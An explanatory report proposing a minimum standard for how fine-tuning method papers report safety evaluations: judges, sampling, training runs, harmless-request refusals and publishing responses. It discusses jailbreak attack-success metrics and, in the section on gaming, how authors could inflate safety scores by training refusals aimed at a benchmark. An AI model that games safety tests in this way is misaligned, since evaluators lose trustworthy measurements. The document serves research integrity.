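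Most accepted papers at NeurIPS 2019 came with code even though the policy was voluntary, so strict enforcement isn't always necessary. Releasing code may also benefit authors by getting more people to use their method. Papers with code received higher review scores at NeurIPS, although at the NLP conferences they were accepted at nearly the same rate as papers without it. Authors have much less to gain from reporting that a new method made a model less safe, so a voluntary rule might work less well for safety scores than it did for code.

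Threats alone don't seem to achieve much. ACL Rolling Review warns that it can reject papers without review if authors fill in the checklist misleadingly or systematically fail to justify their answers, but the contradictions and missing explanations at EMNLP 2025 were all in accepted papers. NeurIPS tells authors that reviewers will be asked to take the checklist into account, but in its 2025 guidelines it told reviewers only to "feel free to use" it.

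Software could catch the simplest mistakes. Jinnath and Zhao recommend that the form disable follow-up questions after a "no" and reject empty explanations. They also want a minimum word count, which seems less useful because it would reward padding. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a language-model assistant that NeurIPS tried out for checklist answers in 2024. But a program that checks only the form can't verify that a "yes" is true. Somebody has to check the paper or the code, and at NeurIPS 2019 reviewers opened the code less than half the time, even when they knew it was there.

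## What should a method paper report about safety at minimum?

A conference that wanted to ask authors about safety testing would first have to decide what a good answer contains. Several research groups have published recommendations, but most wrote for jailbreak researchers or benchmark designers, so their advice needs some adapting for a fine-tuning paper about arithmetic or legal questions.

### What existing proposals recommend

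In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) looked for errors at each stage of a jailbreak evaluation, from the choice of prompts to the final label. They found papers that used as few as 40 prompts, often without explaining how they were chosen. Even with 150 prompts, a measured success rate of 50% has a 95% interval from about 42% to 58%.

Small technical settings also affect the measured attack success rate (ASR). The group ran one well-known jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B, varying details such as the chat template (the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply) and the numerical precision of the weights. All the set-ups were reasonable, but the ASR ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt and was 47% without one.

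Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers run whole benchmarks, document these settings, test defences on harmless prompts as well, sample several responses, use more than one judge, and check about 100 responses by hand. The hand check matters because a judge can treat related models differently. They compared two judges on over five million responses and found that the gap between the judges' scores varied from model to model, even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. A tuned model is likewise derived from its starting model, so the gap may differ between those two as well.

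Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to define what counts as a success, compare only rates that measure the same thing, check that the test requests are really harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each model. When they examined ten "harmful" requests about political activities in one published test set, they found one clear violation of the policy behind the test, seven borderline cases and two acceptable requests. A tuned model that answers more of these requests has not necessarily become less safe.

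The "Minimum Record for Reproduction" by Nguyen and colleagues is the closest of these proposals to a published minimum standard. It covers the definition of success, the source of each request, software versions, generation settings, the judge's instructions, saved responses and repeated runs of the whole experiment. They wrote it for jailbreak benchmarks, so they also ask for attack details that a method paper doesn't need.

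Two overlapping groups at Canada's National Research Council studied fine-tuning itself. Fraser and colleagues make their case mainly by example. They used five training seeds and two temperatures, and also measured the toxicity of answers to hate-speech requests. After tuning on Dolly, Mistral's answers became more toxic, while the average toxicity of Llama's answers changed much less, even though Llama fulfilled more harmful requests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* recommends choosing the checkpoint by task performance and reporting perplexity next to the safety score.

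Yu and colleagues want benchmark designers to state which risks each benchmark doesn't cover. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed did so. They also prefer terms like "observed frequency" to "probability", because a failure rate on a fixed list of prompts doesn't give the chance of harm in real use.

### Where the recommendations conflict

The proposals largely agree on documenting settings and reporting uncertainty, but they differ on how to generate the responses. Beyer's and Nguyen's groups favour sampling at realistic temperatures, but many researchers use greedy decoding, including Gupta and colleagues in their fine-tuning study. Greedy decoding takes little compute and makes results easier to repeat, but it can hide failures. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 plain AdvBench requests 100 times at a temperature of 0.8. Their Qwen3 judge found at least one successful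 response for half of the requests, compared with none when the model answered each request once. An informal check by hand gave a figure of about 42%. For a method paper, a few samples per request at an ordinary temperature seem a fair compromise, with the average over all responses as the main result.

Running a whole benchmark can also conflict with removing requests that aren't really harmful. Authors who drop requests after seeing the responses can, even unintentionally, drop the ones that make their method look bad. It is safer to mark doubtful requests beforehand, run the full list, and report the score with and without them.

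If authors have time to add either a second judge or more human labels, but not both, human labels are more useful. *DataShield* (2026), a paper on finding risky fine-tuning data, uses GPT-4o as its main judge and repeats the evaluation with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A second judge can reveal that a result depends on the choice of judge, but it can't show which judge is right, and both may make the same mistake.

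Training settings are harder to agree on. The SafeTuneBed toolkit by Hossain and colleagues fixes them for each dataset, for example at 50 passes through 5,000 GSM8K problems. This makes methods easier to compare across papers, but the resulting model may not be one anybody would use. A method paper can avoid this problem by reporting safety for the same checkpoint as its task results.

### A nine-item standard

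The table combines the recommendations into a short standard for method papers that make safety claims. "Sourced" means the item comes from at least one proposal for a similar setting. "Inferred" means the item extends advice for others, such as benchmark designers.

| What to report | Failure it guards against | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting and tuned models under identical settings | A changed system prompt or a weak starting model looks like an effect of the method | Inferred from the matched baselines that Nguyen and colleagues want in attack studies |
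| 2. Results on harmful and harmless requests | A model looks safer because it refuses more of everything | Sourced: Beyer and colleagues, for defences |
| 3. The judge's name, version and instructions, and its errors on human-labelled responses from both models | A change in writing style looks like a change in safety | Sourced: Beyer and colleagues, Chouldechova and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues |
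| 4. At least three training runs, with an interval | One lucky seed decides the conclusion | Sourced: Nguyen and colleagues ask for repeated runs; the number three is inferred |
| 5. Decoding settings and number of attempts | Readers compare rates that mean different things | Sourced: Nguyen and colleagues, Yu and colleagues |
| 6. A search for test requests in the fine-tuning data | The model has practised on the test | Inferred from advice by Yu and colleagues to benchmark designers |
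| 7. Task performance of the same checkpoint | A model looks safe because it learned little | Sourced: *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* |
| 8. The response, or at least the label, for every request | Nobody can recheck the result or run a paired test | Sourced: Nguyen and colleagues |
| 9. A sentence on what the tests did not cover | Readers take one score as proof of general safety | Inferred from advice by Yu and colleagues to benchmark designers |

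For the third item, an overall accuracy figure isn't enough. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, found the same problem in research that uses language models to pick out relevant papers for literature reviews. One model found none of the 172 relevant papers but was still 96% accurate, because nearly all the papers were irrelevant. They recommend reporting the full counts of correct and incorrect labels of each kind, which only 24% of the 29 studies they examined did. Readers can use such counts to calculate a judge's true and false positive rates.

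The sixth item covers only data that the authors added. For the starting model's own training data, "unknown" is an acceptable answer.

Some methods, such as those that change a model's style, have no simple accuracy score for the seventh item. *DataShield* handles this by giving the tuned and starting models the same instruction and asking GPT-4o which response is better. This adds another judge with its own biases, but it at least shows whether the tuned model is still useful.

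*Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a paper on how harmless fine-tuning weakens safety, has a good model for the ninth item. It measures safety in two ways and states that "we do not claim utility preservation beyond what is explicitly evaluated". A method paper needs a similar statement about safety, saying that it does not claim safety beyond what it tested.

The standard is designed to leave the choice of benchmark and judge open. It is only a minimum, so a paper that trains agents or recommends its model for medical advice also needs tests of harmful actions or longer conversations.

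### One result, reported twice

Suppose a paper proposes a method for tuning a chat model on legal questions. Its only statement about safety is this:

> Our method preserves safety, with a refusal rate of 97.0% on 500 harmful requests, compared with 96.8% for the starting model.

The authors trained the model once, used greedy decoding and counted refusals with a phrase list. To follow the standard, they would train the model three times, give the starting model and all three tuned models 500 harmful and 250 harmless requests, and sample five responses to each request. A language model would judge harm, and the phrase list would still count refusals.

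| Measure | Starting model | Tuned models (average) | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to legal questions | 61.0% | 74.0% | +13.0 (10.5 to 15.5) |
| Harmful requests: response contains a refusal phrase | 96.4% | 96.4% | 0.0 (−1.0 to 1.0) |
| Harmful requests: response is harmful | 2.0% | 4.9% | +2.9 (1.4 to 4.4) |
| Harmless requests: model refuses | 6.0% | 12.4% | +6.4 (2.8 to 10.0) |

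The refusal rate hasn't changed, but the rate of harmful responses has more than doubled. Only 3.6% of the tuned models' responses lack a refusal phrase, so more than a quarter of the harmful responses must contain one. The tuned models also refuse twice as many harmless requests.

The intervals come from the three training runs. The harmful rate rose by 2.3, 3.5 and 2.9 points, which gives a standard deviation of 0.6. With three runs, the 95% multiplier is 4.30:

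$$2.9 \pm 4.30 \times \frac{0.6}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 2.9 \pm 1.5$$

The interval applies only to these 500 requests.

The authors then check the judge by labelling 200 responses to harmful requests, 100 from the starting model and 100 from the tuned models. Each set of 100 contains 50 responses that the judge flagged as harmful and 50 that it did not. The authors agree that 41 of the 50 flagged responses from the starting model are harmful, and 43 of the 50 from the tuned models. Removing the estimated false alarms lowers the two rates to about 1.6% and 4.2%, so the increase remains. The authors find no harm in the 100 unflagged responses, though the judge could still have missed a few cases.

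The authors would now have to write something like this:

> On single English requests without jailbreaks, tuning raised the rate of harmful responses from 2.0% to 4.9% and the refusal rate on harmless requests from 6.0% to 12.4%. We did not test longer conversations or tool use.

The method still improves legal answers by 13 points, so the paper is worth publishing. A law firm that wanted to use the model would now know to add safety training or a filter first.

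### What the tests would cost

The full version in this example requires

$$750 \text{ requests} \times 5 \text{ samples} \times 4 \text{ models} = 15{,}000 \text{ responses}$$

Generating 15,000 responses of 500 tokens each means generating 7.5 million tokens, which takes about an hour if the researchers' hardware produces 2,000 tokens per second in batches. The judge also has to read all the responses, but its own replies can be very short. A person would need a little over three hours to label 200 responses at a minute each.

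Jailbreak research takes much more compute than the test above. Beyer and colleagues estimate that PAIR, one of the more efficient attacks, needs 60,000 forward passes per request, at one token per pass. The test above needs 10,000 passes per request in total for all four models, since it generates 20 responses of 500 tokens each.

Other fine-tuning studies have also generated far more responses on modest hardware. Fraser's group used an A100 graphics card to collect 432 sets of responses to 440 requests, or about 190,000 responses. *Beyond Creed* trained its models on three RTX 5090s, which are consumer cards. It also reviewed the responses on which its judges disagreed, with the models' identities hidden, and gave all 12 tuned models two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Safety was the main subject of both studies, though, so the researchers had more reason to spend time on it.

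The two extra training runs usually require the most resources. If a LoRA run takes three hours, they add six hours. If a run takes a week on a large cluster, few groups can repeat it. The rest can report one run and say that the result applies to that particular model, not to the method in general.

Authors with limited compute should cut the number of responses sampled per request before they cut the number of training runs. Sampling one response per request would reduce the total to 3,000 responses, and three training runs would still show how much the score depends on the seed.

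### Could shared software do most of the work?

SafeTuneBed automates several of these steps. A researcher records each experiment's model, data, training settings and tests in a short Python file. One command then runs every checkpoint through every chosen test and writes the results as a table for the paper. This makes it easy to test the starting model and the tuned models in the same way.

However, the toolkit's built-in tests don't meet the standard. Its two safety benchmarks contain only harmful requests, and it calculates ASR by checking responses against a list of refusal phrases. GPT-4o-mini also scores harmfulness, but only on a sample of 150 responses per benchmark. Researchers can add their own tests with a little code, so if someone added XSTest's harmless requests, everyone else could reuse them. People would still have to label the responses, but the toolkit could select which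 ones to label and hide which model wrote them.

Beyer and colleagues report that researchers often avoid shared jailbreak software because it is unreliable, inflexible or too complicated, and nobody guarantees to maintain it. Academics advance their careers more by developing new methods than by spending years fixing other people's bugs. A small script that tests any saved model might therefore last longer than a framework that also manages training.

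### A lighter option for papers that make no safety claim

Yu and colleagues worry that recommendations like theirs could deepen inequality between research groups, because adopting them takes resources. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend good practice, but they acknowledge that they did not repeat their full experiment or validate their Qwen3 judge.

A refusal test would also make little sense when the starting model never had safety training or the tuned model only outputs a category. Rewriting the harmful requests as multiple-choice questions can help in the second case, but it's a lot of work for a model with a narrow task such as sorting invoices.

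Authors who did not test safety could write, "We did not test how this method affects safety, and we make no claim about it." This requires no experiments and is more informative than leaving safety out. If a paper doesn't mention safety, readers can't tell whether the authors never tested it or tested it and left out a bad result. An honest statement that they didn't test it rules out the second possibility.

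In their own field, Madeyski and colleagues also make separate recommendations for studies that benchmark models and studies that use one for a real review. For method papers, the standard could depend on what the authors claim. They would have to meet the full standard if they say that their method preserves or improves safety, or if they recommend the tuned model for public use.

The danger is that everyone would choose the lighter option. Authors who now report a refusal rate might stop, and readers would lose an easy way to spot severe damage. Authors should therefore be free to report a quick check of one training run on one benchmark, as long as they describe it accurately. They could write "we looked for a large drop in refusals and found none", but "our method preserves safety" would claim more than the check shows.

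### Gaming and premature standards

Authors could meet all nine items and still mislead readers. They could try several benchmarks and report the most flattering one, or add training examples that resemble the test. Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a defence whose developers trained a model against one jailbreak. The model resisted similar attacks fairly well but remained vulnerable to PAIR, which works differently. Authors could similarly train a model to refuse blunt requests like those in AdvBench without copying any AdvBench prompts, and a search for overlapping prompts would find nothing.

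Testing the model on harmless requests would expose the crudest way to raise a safety score, which is to teach the model to refuse anything suspicious. Publishing the model's responses would let other researchers score them with a different judge. Neither would stop authors from hiding a benchmark they tried and dropped. Requiring authors to list every safety test they ran would make such an omission dishonest, but reviewers couldn't easily check the list.

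Another objection is that the field isn't ready for a standard. Beyer's group gives a fair account of this view, noting that judges are steadily improving, that small samples are enough when effects are large, and that image generation advanced quickly even though researchers criticised its metrics.

The comparison with images is weaker than it looks because people can see when a picture is bad, so a flawed metric doesn't hide the problem for long. A loss of safety could go unnoticed for years, since hardly anyone sends harmful requests to a model from a paper about arithmetic. Method papers also typically claim that nothing changed, and a small sample is poor support for that claim because it can miss a real change.

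The details should still be open to revision. The three training runs and 200 labels are rough guesses about what is feasible, and nobody has tested whether they are the best use of the effort. Researchers could test this by applying the standard to a few dozen published papers and counting how often each item changes the conclusion. Items that rarely do could be dropped.

### Publishing the responses

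Under the eighth item, authors should publish responses, some of which may contain dangerous instructions. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping enough information for an audit while handling sensitive outputs appropriately, but they don't give details.

The safest option is to publish only an identifier and a label for each response. These contain no harmful text and are enough for a paired comparison of the two models, but readers can't check the labels. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many problems with attack success rates can't be corrected afterwards without very detailed records, and they had to run new experiments for their own case study.

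Authors could instead publish most responses, withhold the dangerous ones, and share those with other researchers on request. The decision should depend on the subject, because a fake restaurant review does little damage in public but working instructions for a weapon could do a great deal. Withholding responses protects less if the authors also release the tuned model, because anyone could then generate similar ones.

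The people who label responses need some protection too. In the example, they would read roughly 84 harmful responses. A research group can reduce the strain by sharing the work and letting people skip subjects they find distressing.

### Who could enforce this?

Conferences have the most direct influence because they already require checklists. They could add a question on whether the authors tested safety in full, ran a limited check, or did not test it. One of these answers would be true for every paper, so the form wouldn't need a "not applicable" box. Authors who chose the first answer would point to a table with the results.

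Reviewers could check much of that table in a minute or two by looking for the starting model, the harmless requests, the number of training runs and the judge's error counts. They could also compare the abstract with the answer on the form, and ask authors who ran only a limited check to remove a claim that their method is safe. That may be the most useful thing they could do, and it requires no new experiments.

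Madeyski and colleagues likewise call on journal editors and reviewers to routinely require the recommended details. This may be necessary, since most of the papers in their study left out counts that the authors must have had.

Conference rules don't apply to papers that appear only as preprints, or to the many tuned models shared online without a paper. Websites that host models could ask uploaders the same question and show the answer next to the download link. They couldn't verify every answer, but a company choosing between two models could at least see which uploader reported a safety test.
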